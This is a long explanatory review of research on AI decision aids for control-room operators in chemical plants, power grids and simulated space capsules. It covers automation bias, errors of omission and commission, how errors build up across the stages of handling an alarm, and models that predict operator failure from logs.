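Researchers have tested some newer assistants only as software. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) describes an assistant that combines a language model with plant documents and a predictive module. One experiment tested whether it could deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the nuclear reaction. Another tested whether it could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. The assistant could carry out commands and adjust the reactor's operating parameters. These tests measure the quality of the assistant's output but not whether an operator would notice it, understand it or catch a mistake in it.

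The same applies to an assistant for power grids, where operators must relieve overloaded lines before failures spread and cause a blackout. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes software that suggests changes to how the grid is connected and predicts their effects. The operator compares the suggestions and confirms one. The software produces the suggestions in less than three seconds, not counting the time the operator needs to compare them.

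At least one such tool is already in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators in a grid control room several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the decision to them. The paper calls it one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a control room, but uses it to illustrate a general framework and does not compare operators' errors with and without the tool.

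### Correct advice in a simulated space capsule

More detailed evidence on people comes from AutoCAMS, a simulator in which one person supervises the life-support system of a space capsule, a task similar to control-room work. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their normal ranges until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator must then find the cause and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds, while controlling the affected part by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault remains.

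AutoCAMS hides each reading until the operator clicks on it, then displays it for ten seconds. The logs therefore show which readings the operator looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three received an automatic diagnosis of each fault. The first of these three got only the diagnosis. The second also got a list of actions to carry out, much like Group 4 in the formaldehyde experiment. The third had the most automated aid, in which the computer carried out the actions itself once the student had approved them. Before the experiment, all the students had practised without an aid in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on the faults.

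While the aids worked properly, people with one correctly diagnosed nearly 100 per cent of faults, compared with 91 per cent for people without one. They were also faster, kept the oxygen level in range better and reported less workload. In another process-control simulation, described in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) also found that a correct aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered workload.

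The formaldehyde experiment left open whether Group 4 was faster because of what the advice said or because it came early, and these results help answer that. In AutoCAMS, a master alarm announced the fault to everyone at the same time, with or without an aid, so the time the aid saved must have come from its diagnosis. The formaldehyde suggestions may therefore have helped both by giving a diagnosis and by coming early, although a participant who already had the right procedure open would have had less to gain from a diagnosis.

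Manzey and colleagues found fewer errors but the formaldehyde researchers did not, probably because of two differences in method. Each of Manzey's groups diagnosed 252 faults (18 per person) while the aids worked properly, whereas each formaldehyde group produced about 21 outcomes per scenario. Manzey and colleagues also counted an error whenever the first repair order was wrong, even if the person later corrected it, but the formaldehyde error rate left out corrected errors.

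Manzey and colleagues then switched the aids off to see whether people had lost any skill. Participants' diagnoses were as accurate as before, and faster. But people who had let the computer carry out the actions got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range, while those who had carried them out by hand improved. This gives some support to suggestions that operators have to carry out themselves, as in the formaldehyde plant. However, the experiment lasted only a few hours, and skills in a real control room might decline over years.

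### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

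Both could happen with the methanol tank. Suppose that the nitrogen has stopped but the AI detects no fault and recommends only monitoring the plant. An operator who relies on this and doesn't look at the tank makes an omission error. If the AI blames the pressure control when the nitrogen supply has failed, an operator who keeps adjusting the valve without checking the flow makes a commission error. (An omission error in this sense is not the same as the forgotten steps that Reason calls omissions.)

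Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 undergraduates in a task similar to flying a plane. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

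People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. One person followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

These participants followed the aid when it was wrong, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Too much trust alone does not explain this, because they estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They may have had too little attention to spare for checking, since the joystick task never stopped.

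The aid still helped overall, as people who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But this total gives every event the same weight, even though causing one explosion in a chemical plant would outweigh preventing five trivial errors.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues also tested what happens when an aid makes its first mistake after 18 correct diagnoses. Participants knew this could happen because the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

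| Aid | Correct diagnoses while the aid worked | Wrong on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | About 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic actions | About 100% | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid did so. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis had the same training, so most of them could probably have identified the fault without an aid.

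It is possible to estimate how often such an aid would have to be wrong before it did more harm than good. Suppose that it misdiagnoses a share w of all faults, that people follow 43 per cent of these wrong diagnoses, and that they make no errors when it is right. People without an aid get 9 per cent of faults wrong. The two error rates are equal when

0.43 × w = 0.09

so w is about 0.21. By this estimate, the aid reduces the number of errors unless it is wrong more than about one time in five. This is only a rough guide. People would become more careful with an aid that was wrong so often, and the errors it caused might be worse than those it prevented. An aid is most likely to be wrong about faults that its designers did not foresee, and the written procedures may not cover these either.

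Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who caught the mistake slowed down. Noticing the contradiction could have caused the slowing, so the difference in reading time alone doesn't explain why the others missed it.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom had the most automated aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it, and the participant had to say which readings they had checked and what they had seen. Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal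 when it was much too low. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The evidence comes from very few people, but it suggests that clicking on a reading doesn't prove an operator has taken it in. To verify a suggestion about the methanol tank, a member of Group 4 would also have had to notice a low nitrogen flow, and a glance at the right mimic might not have been enough.

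### What happens after the aid has failed once

In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. This made them much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of these 44 people followed it, compared with nine of the other 44.

Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early mistake and recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. They kept checking carefully even as their trust returned, looking up 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent in the other half. Researchers who only asked people about trust would have missed this lasting change.

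Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, write that operators sometimes rely on automation too much because it has worked well for a long time before its first failure. There was no sign of this effect over short periods in the second experiment. Among people who had not seen an earlier mistake, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. This difference is in the opposite direction, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Months of correct suggestions in a real control room could have a different effect.

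Experiments give mixed evidence on whether more automated aids mislead people more. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. An earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, supports this. When pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft, wrong information harmed their decisions more if the aid also recommended what to do. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, the three aids misled roughly equal numbers of people, but with only 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

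### Missing and late advice

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used an earlier version of AutoCAMS to test what happens when the aid gives no warning. They analysed data from 23 engineering students. All had heard that the aid could fail, but only half had experienced this in training, where the aid missed two of ten faults.

In the main session, the aid correctly announced and diagnosed the first nine faults, then missed the tenth. Among people who had only heard about possible failures, 80 per cent did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed faults. The first group learned quickly, and when the aid missed another fault later in the session, only 22 per cent of them failed to respond in time.

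However, experience with missed faults did not help people catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the session, 74 per cent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. The training had made people look at the readings more often while everything seemed normal, but it hadn't made them check diagnoses more thoroughly. They had apparently learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one.

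The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely between these experiments, even though they came from the same laboratory and used similar simulations. It was 74 per cent in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 43 per cent in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and 20 per cent among people in the second who had not seen an earlier mistake. Participants in the second experiment had two practice sessions before the main one, which may explain some of the difference. The groups were also small, so the variation could be due to chance. None of these percentages is a good prediction of how often operators in a real control room would follow a wrong diagnosis.

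Wickens and colleagues gave participants several trials with a perfect aid, then gave some of them wrong advice and others none. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This result is compatible with the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which 80 per cent of people missed an unannounced fault. People who get no alarm may not know that there is a fault, but they can still work on a known fault if they only lose the advice about it.

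In the formaldehyde plant, the ordinary alarm would still have sounded if the AI had missed the fault. This backup should make omission errors less dangerous than in AutoCAMS, as long as operators still watch the alarm list.

None of these experiments varied how late the advice arrived. A late suggestion could interrupt an operator who is already carrying out the right remedy, or correct an operator who has chosen the wrong remedy. Scenario 2 of the formaldehyde experiment came closest to testing the effect of delay, because the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, but no comparison group got the right diagnosis immediately.

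### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators might be better at catching wrong advice if they had to form their own view before seeing it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this idea on judgements of criminal cases. It gave 150 people in Spain three cases, with witness statements and an assessment of the defendant's guilt that supposedly came from an AI. The assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others judged first.

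In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged first gave the correct answer, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. After the first group also saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer, 43 per cent were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who had seen it from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment, 15 who saw it first and 10 who judged first, which is too few to compare the two orders. Another 58 gave the correct answer, and the remaining 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Counting only commission errors would therefore miss much of the possible harm. Some of those 67 may have been unsure anyway, because two of the seven witness statements in each case were ambiguous.

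People who judged first also did worse when the AI was right. In the first two cases, 63 per cent of people who saw its assessment first were correct both times, compared with 35 per cent of those who had to judge without it. Asking control-room operators for their own diagnosis first would also take time, and saving time was the clearest benefit of the formaldehyde suggestions. Unlike someone judging a criminal case, a plant operator can also try a small change and see how the readings respond.

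### Whether experts do better

Nearly all participants in these process-control experiments were students, as were most in the formaldehyde experiment. One could object that experienced operators would know when to reject an AI suggestion. Some evidence supports this, but most of it comes from outside control rooms.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions had much weaker evidence for it. The survey attributes much of the difference to motivation, since people have little reason to check advice about a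 task that doesn't matter to them. The experts' knowledge could matter just as much, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of motivation.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The pilots in the icing experiment made worse decisions when their aid was wrong than when they had no aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

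In the second AutoCAMS experiment, people made far fewer commission errors after seeing the aid fail once, so the claim that training can't prevent automation bias is probably too strong. The claim fits the evidence better if "training" means practice with an aid that always works, or a warning that the aid might fail.

Knowing how to solve a problem is also not enough to keep people from following wrong advice. The AutoCAMS participants had trained for hours, yet many followed the aid's wrong diagnosis of a fault that nearly all of those without an aid solved. The formaldehyde participants had less than an hour of training, so they would have been less able to recognise a bad suggestion, but many of them preferred the on-screen procedures, which might have protected them.

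Correct advice reduced errors in AutoCAMS but had no clear effect in Scenario 3 of the formaldehyde experiment. The difficulty of the task is a better explanation for this difference than expertise. In AutoCAMS, the fault ended a minute after the correct repair order. In Scenario 3, even a person with a perfect diagnosis had to keep the reactor cool until the end. Expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, since both experiments used mostly students.

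## Why suggestions leave errors in place

An AI suggestion mainly helps the operator diagnose the cause of an alarm and choose an action, which are two of the five stages of handling it. The operator still has to notice the suggestion, carry it out and check the result, and can fail at any of these even if the advice is perfect.

### How errors add up over the five stages

Invented error rates can illustrate how much this matters. The example assumes that an operator succeeds only if every stage goes right, errors at different stages are independent, and nobody recovers from an error.

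| Stage | No advice | Advice | Advice plus a second source to reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Diagnosing | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Choosing | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Reconciling the two sources | – | – | 8% |
| Carrying out | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Checking | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Overall failure** | **34%** | **21%** | **27%** |

Without advice, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66, so the operator fails 34 per cent of the time. With advice, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.79, and the failure rate falls to 21 per cent. The advice prevents about two thirds of the errors in diagnosing and choosing, but only about two fifths of the failures. Even advice that prevented every error at those two stages would leave a failure rate of 14 per cent.

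The last column adds an 8 per cent chance that operators go wrong while reconciling the advice with a written procedure. This cancels nearly half of the benefit, and a 17 per cent chance would cancel all of it. Overlooking the advice also reduces the benefit. If operators miss one suggestion in five and then do as well as they would have without it, the failure rate rises from 21 to 24 per cent.

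Real operators recover from some errors, as some members of Group 1 did after following the wrong procedure, so these figures are too high for the assumed stage rates. Errors also tend to cluster, because a tired or confused operator may make mistakes at several stages of the same event. The formaldehyde suggestions also helped a little at stages other than diagnosis and choice, since they could appear before the alarm and change if the fault persisted.

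The calculation also assumes that the operator carries out the remedy once. In Scenario 3, the operator had to keep adjusting the reactor's cooling until the end. If that takes ten adjustments, each with a 5 per cent chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. A correct diagnosis at the start doesn't reduce this chance, although a good suggestion before each adjustment could.

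One result from the logs fits this account. Group 4's reaction time improved the most, but when Amazu and colleagues built a Bayesian network to predict failure, their algorithm found no reaction-time threshold that improved the prediction. This may be partly because most failures happened in Scenario 3, where switching to manual sooner could not fix the fault.

### Attention in an alarm flood

The observers saw some members of Group 4 overlook a suggestion at first and everyone in Scenario 3 work on alarms other than the reactor alarm. The alarms may have drawn attention away from the suggestions. This is an inference from the two observations, but a plausible one, because the suggestion box marked a change only with a blinking button, on the same screen as a fast-growing alarm list.

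The main argument of *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts that the designers couldn't automate. In Scenario 3, these included calling the supervisor and deciding which of many alarms to ignore. Bainbridge also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, although they need alarms to find the right part of a large plant quickly. Her paper is a short review that often gives only the conclusions of the studies it cites.

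The findings in her review conflict on whether computer help works better when people are busy. Ephrath and Young found that pilots in a complex cockpit simulator controlled the aircraft better with an autopilot, but people controlling a single variable did better by hand. This suggests that help is most useful under a high workload. But Sinaiko observed that people let a computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

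The two findings may be compatible, because an autopilot takes over a task, whereas an AI suggestion gives the operator more to read and the same controls to move. This could explain why advice helped less in the alarm flood than in the two tank scenarios, but nobody has tested that explanation by letting the AI carry out some of the actions in the formaldehyde plant.

The number of alarms was also the variable most closely related to failure in the network built by Amazu and colleagues, while the type of support was among the least closely related. This is weak evidence that alarms cause failure, because Scenario 3 had more alarms by design and was also harder for other reasons, and because an operator who is losing control of the reactor sets off more alarms.

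Another possible reason for the weak results in Scenario 3 is that the AI's models covered only two of the scenario's tasks, so operators had no advice on most of the alarms they saw. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also suggest that behavior varied so much within each group in this complex task that a difference between the groups was hard to detect.

### Two sources of guidance

The observers reported that some people who followed both the suggestions and the on-screen procedures became confused and did worse. Bainbridge describes an earlier study, presented by Ephrath in a 1980 talk, in which computer help made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. She gives no figures for the size of the effect.

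The logs show that Group 4 opened significantly fewer procedures than Group 3 in Scenario 1, so the suggestions seem to have replaced some reading of the procedures. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in Scenarios 2 and 3 (p = 0.535 and 0.136), so in these harder scenarios many people probably read the suggestions in addition to the procedures.

But Scenario 2 is also where Group 4 had milder consequences than Group 3. Either having both sources isn't always harmful, or the head start more than made up for the harm. A group average could also hide a few people who did badly because they tried to follow both.

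Operators may also have used both sources because they were already confused. Someone who doesn't understand the fault has more reason to consult everything on the screen, and would do worse than average with any number of sources. The observers could see who was using both sources but not why. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign operators to get the suggestions alone, the procedures alone or both. In this experiment, everyone with suggestions also had the procedures.

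### Not knowing whether an action has worked

Checking is difficult in a plant that responds slowly. Bainbridge notes that people controlling something by hand often see the result within seconds, soon enough to correct many of their own errors. When they set up automatic equipment without adequate feedback, they make the same types of error but may not find out in time to correct them.

She also explains that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. If the reading then looks wrong, inexperienced operators can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they have misjudged the adjustment. In Scenario 2, even the correct action looks wrong at first, because the backup nitrogen supply is slow to start.

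Amazu and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that people following the AI's suggestions often didn't know whether their actions were working. Participants also complained that nothing on the screen showed whether they had succeeded. In response, the researchers added a pop-up message at the end of the test. Participants found it helpful, but a message at the end can't help anyone decide whether to wait or act during a fault.

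The AI's advice changed when the readings changed, but a new suggestion could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong, that the remedy had failed, or that the remedy had worked. An operator who saw the button blink had to work out which. Nobody measured how often people misread a change, so it is only a conjecture that such misreadings caused errors.

Uncertainty about results affected all four groups, so it helps explain why errors persisted with AI but not why Group 4 might have done worse than another group. Some of this uncertainty came from the written procedures, which didn't always say how long to wait. When a step gave no waiting time, participants under time pressure were tempted to act at once.

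### Acting without understanding

A short instruction saves time by leaving out the steps that would have shown the operator why it is correct. The omission matters most when something unexpected happens next. Bainbridge explains that operators build up a picture over time of what the process is doing and what they will need to do later, rather than just remembering readings. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching and must act quickly has much less information.

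She also cites research showing that people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning. She speculates that operators might therefore learn less about the plant from a display that is very easy to read. The same speculation would apply to a suggestion that needs no thought.

An example from industry shows how understanding the software can help an operator, although the software in this case adjusts the plant itself. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer interviewed by Chemical Processing, watched two operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. When a cooling fan belt broke, the first operator knew that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he adjusted the software to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The second operator had a cut in the feed rate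 but could say only that the software had made it. Strobhar chose the example to make a point, and the two failures were not identical.

In the formaldehyde experiment, the evidence for a loss of understanding is Group 4's lower score on the spoken awareness questions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-reliance on the AI. But Amazu and colleagues asked Group 4 partly different questions, which tested whether people had read the suggestion more than whether they understood the plant. Until somebody asks both groups the same questions at the same time, a loss of understanding is only one possible explanation for the score, and it is conjecture that lower understanding leads to particular errors.

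The newer trials don't fit well with Bainbridge's prediction that people following advice react more slowly, and with less coordination, than people who can work out the steps themselves. Group 4 reacted faster than Group 3, and people with an aid were also faster in the space-capsule trials, where nobody got an earlier warning. However, Bainbridge's comparison is with an operator who already knows what to do, and most participants in these trials were students. Advice could easily speed up a novice who would otherwise have to search for a remedy but slow down an expert who would have acted from memory.

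### Too little trust and too much

Trust affects whether a suggestion changes what an operator does. Operators lose the benefit of good advice when they distrust it and adopt the AI's errors when they trust bad advice. Ideally, their trust would match the advice's reliability, a match researchers call calibration.

The observers thought trust largely determined who used the AI, but some of the reluctance may have arisen because the button for accepting a suggestion was missing at first. Amazu and colleagues write that some participants turned to the on-screen procedures out of frustration. An observer could take this for distrust whether or not the participants believed the advice.

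The questionnaires and logs provide only correlations. Besides the link between trust and faster reactions, Abbas and colleagues found that people whose settings were further from the AI's recommended values took longer to recover the plant. Distrust may have led them to ignore good advice, but people who struggled with the controls would also end up far from the recommended values, whether or not they trusted the AI.

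Abbas and colleagues examined many pairs of variables and reported the correlations stronger than 0.4. Only about 25 people used the AI, and in a sample that small, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated variables will correlate that strongly by chance. Some of the reported correlations are therefore probably accidental, and it is hard to know which.

Some distrust is part of an operator's job. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that if operators see something they can't explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because they have to keep the plant safe. He also warned against carrying out a recommendation without knowing why the problem exists. A unit can underperform because of a restricted heat exchanger, an instrument that is starting to plug or a change in the feed, and the same correction may have different effects downstream in each case.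 This is one engineer's opinion, but it suggests experienced operators might reject more suggestions than students do, including good ones.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with skill and status. Operators who keep practising know they can take over if necessary, while those who only watch have a very boring job that carries a lot of responsibility.

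Too much trust is harder to study in the formaldehyde plant because the experimenters never made the AI give wrong advice, so the evidence that people follow wrong suggestions comes from the trials with faulty aids. Bainbridge gives a reason why telling operators to check the computer may not solve this problem. If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more information than an operator can in the time available, the operator can't verify its decision in that time. The operator can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

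For example, an operator can check the diagnosis by looking at the nitrogen flow, but nothing on the screen shows why the exact control value should be 5.6 cubic metres an hour and not 5.3. According to Abbas and colleagues, people who said that the exact value increased their trust also tended to react sooner. A precise number may be reassuring because the operator doesn't have to choose one, even though it adds no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

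### Instructions that don't match the screen

An operator who accepts a suggestion still has to find the right control and enter the right value, which is harder if the text and the screen use different names or formats. Based on the experiment, Amazu and colleagues recommend using the same terms and number of decimal places in procedures and on displays. They also advise retraining operators whenever the terms change, because those who learned the old ones may misunderstand the new ones.

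These recommendations imply that participants ran into such mismatches, but Amazu and colleagues don't report how often, or whether anyone moved the wrong control as a result. They do report that when one procedure referred participants to another, participants kept track but had to search again and found it distracting. Such referrals could also make it easier to lose one's place, a common cause of forgotten steps.

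Such mismatches and confusing displays like the two blue buttons are the easiest of these problems to fix, so they are poor evidence of a general limit to AI suggestions.

### Novices and a prototype

Inexperienced participants and an unfinished system may explain most of these errors. The participants had less than an hour of training and had never used the AI during a real fault. The researchers improved the displays and procedures after a usability study, but some problems remained in the main experiment. A company that tested a mature product on its own operators might find far fewer errors.

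This serious objection probably applies to some of the errors. Better labels would have prevented some confusion, and more practice would have made people less likely to overlook the suggestion box. Experienced operators would also have known roughly how long the plant takes to respond.

When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers to their regression, neither training nor familiarity helped to predict failure. But nearly everyone in the experiment was a novice operator, so experience varied little. The regression also included the self-rated awareness score, and one of that questionnaire's ten items is familiarity with the situation. The separate familiarity rating may have dropped out of the model partly because the awareness score already contained some of the same information. The result is therefore very little guide to what would happen with professional operators.

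The trials with wrong advice are somewhat better evidence. The space-capsule participants were also students, but they had trained for hours, so short training can't fully explain the errors with AI.

The advice could also help experienced operators less. Ashcraft thinks AI advisers are most useful to newer staff, because veterans can often reach the same conclusion faster on their own. In the calculation above, an expert who gets only 5 per cent of diagnoses and 3 per cent of choices wrong has a failure rate of 21 per cent without advice, and perfect advice could reduce it only to 14 per cent. Experts would probably make fewer errors at the other stages too, but because of their skill, not the AI.

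Plants also can't count on having such experts. Bainbridge points out that control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of watching automation. She worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

The objection and the five-stage account are partly compatible. If a clearer display prevents wrong button presses, that confirms the prototype was flawed, but it doesn't show that AI suggestions can prevent them. The two disagree about what AI suggestions would add once the display was good and the operators experienced.

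A new experiment could test this by having professional operators work in the same control room with the original interface and a corrected one, each with and without AI suggestions. Observers who didn't know the hypothesis could count errors at each stage from the screen recordings, including errors that operators later fixed. If the prototype was the main problem, suggestions should clearly reduce failures with the corrected interface, even in the alarm flood. If advice has a more general limit, it should reduce errors in diagnosing and choosing, but operators should still forget steps, press wrong buttons and give up too early about as often as they do without it.

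An experiment that counted only failures would have to be very large. With one fault per person, researchers would need about 170 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 34 to 21 per cent. They would need more than 700 per group to detect the harm from a second source of guidance, a rise from 21 to 27 per cent. Researchers would learn much more from the few professional operators a company can spare if they gave each operator many faults, as the space-capsule trials did, and recorded where each attempt went wrong.

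## Predicting from live data that an operator will fail

The suggestion system in the formaldehyde experiment did not take into account whether the operator had opened the right mimic or was working through unrelated alarms. Abbas and colleagues, like Amazu and colleagues, propose analysing the operator's actions as well, so that operators can get help before an error causes damage. Both papers report predicting failure with high accuracy, but only from recordings of completed scenarios.

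### What a control room can record

Most of the data can be collected without extra equipment. Many plants store process readings and operators' actions in a database called a historian, although Amazu and colleagues note that companies rarely analyse the actions. The simulator's logs similarly record the alarms, the operator's responses to them, the mimics and on-screen procedures the operator opens, the control changes, and the time of each event.

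The logs show only what happens on the screens, so they would not record someone asking a colleague for help. Data historians in real plants may also be harder to use. Amazu and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which the way a gas company recorded events made it difficult to extract meaningful measures of behaviour from its data.

In *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) used wearable sensors to record the brain activity and eye movements of 30 nuclear engineering students as they answered questions about a simulated reactor. Their software distinguished attentive from inattentive trials with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the students were attentive in about 82 per cent of trials across the study, so calling every trial attentive would have been nearly as accurate. The researchers also split the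 trials at random, so the same student could appear in both the training and test data.

An attentive operator can still fail by choosing the wrong remedy. Amazu and colleagues prefer the logs to wearables, which they consider too intrusive for daily work.

### A hidden state interpreted as coming failure

Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which treats a series of observations as the product of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Its transition probabilities are the chances of moving from one state to another at each step, and its emission probabilities are the chances of each observation in each state. The model updates the probability of each state with every new observation.

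Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that one state is associated with failure and currently has a probability of 10 per cent. At each step, an operator in this state has a 95 per cent chance of staying in it, and an operator outside it has a 2 per cent chance of entering it. Before the next observation, the probability is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.113

Several alarms then go off together, which is ten times as likely in this state as outside it. The odds of being in this state therefore rise tenfold, from 0.113 / 0.887 ≈ 0.127 to 1.27, which is a probability of about 56 per cent.

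The model received process readings, alarms and operator actions for every second of the experiment. Abbas and colleagues chose to use three states after an automated search for the best settings. The states had no preset meanings. After fitting the model, the team compared the states with a list of the participants who had failed. They report that the state labelled "2" appeared when participants failed Scenario 3, the alarm flood, and never when they succeeded. They therefore interpret it as a sign of coming failure and report an accuracy of 95.8 per cent.

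Amazu and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of Groups 3 and 4 failed this scenario, so predicting failure for everybody would have been about 67 per cent accurate. The model did much better, at 95.8 per cent, but Abbas and colleagues don't explain whether that figure refers to participants or to seconds. They also write that the model could forecast failure "well in advance" but don't report how many minutes of warning it gave.

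A bigger problem is that Abbas and colleagues report no test on new people. In their preprint, they describe joining all participants' recordings into a single file for the model, then deciding what state 2 meant by checking who had failed. Their results show that the model can separate successes from failures in recordings it has already processed, but it may do worse with a new operator.

The absence of false warnings is also weak evidence, because only about 15 people in these two groups succeeded in Scenario 3. Even if all 15 had been new to the model, zero false warnings would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 per cent.

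It is also unclear whether the model detects a struggling operator or just a plant in trouble. Its inputs include plant readings and alarms, and both change when a reactor overheats. A graph of the reactor temperature might give as early a warning, but Abbas and colleagues don't make this comparison. They do show that plant, alarm and operator variables all contribute to the condensed data that the model uses. But the condensing method selects the variables that account for most of the variation, which aren't necessarily the ones that predict failure.

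One of the model's settings, "is_lr", probably stands for "left-to-right", meaning that the model can only move forward through its states. If so, the model can never leave the last state and would keep predicting failure for an operator who had recovered.

### Regression and Bayesian networks

Amazu and colleagues took a simpler approach. They summarised each participant's performance in each scenario as a set of totals and times, then trained models to classify it as a success or a failure. Their logistic regression uses the formula

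P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where the x values are the inputs and the b values are weights that the model learns. In the stepwise version, a program adds the most useful input, removes any that no longer help, and repeats this until nothing improves the model. It selected the scenario, the number of alarms, the group, the number of mimics opened and the response time.

In the version with all the inputs, the risk of failure was higher when there were more alarms and lower when operators opened more mimics. The second result doesn't fit the observers' impression that operators opened extra mimics because they were lost. Opening more mimics may help operators avoid failure, or operators who keep the plant running may have more time to open them.

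The team also built two kinds of Bayesian network. A naive Bayes model combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were unrelated once the outcome is known. A tree-augmented model lets each input also depend on one other input, which helps when two inputs largely measure the same thing.

| Model | Accuracy | Failures detected | Failure predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise logistic regression | 86% | 71% | 77% |
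| Naive Bayes | 88% | 77% | 78% |
| Tree-augmented Bayesian network | 90% | 78% | 84% |

The test sets for the Bayesian networks contained 82 cases, of which about 23 were failures, so always predicting success would have been 72 per cent accurate. A better comparison is a rule that ignores the operator and predicts failure in Scenario 3 and success in the other two. By the tree-augmented network's estimates of how often people succeeded, this rule would be right about 82 per cent of the time. Information about alarms, mimics and times adds only about 8 percentage points. In a real plant, no one would know in advance whether the next fault will be as hard as Scenario 3.

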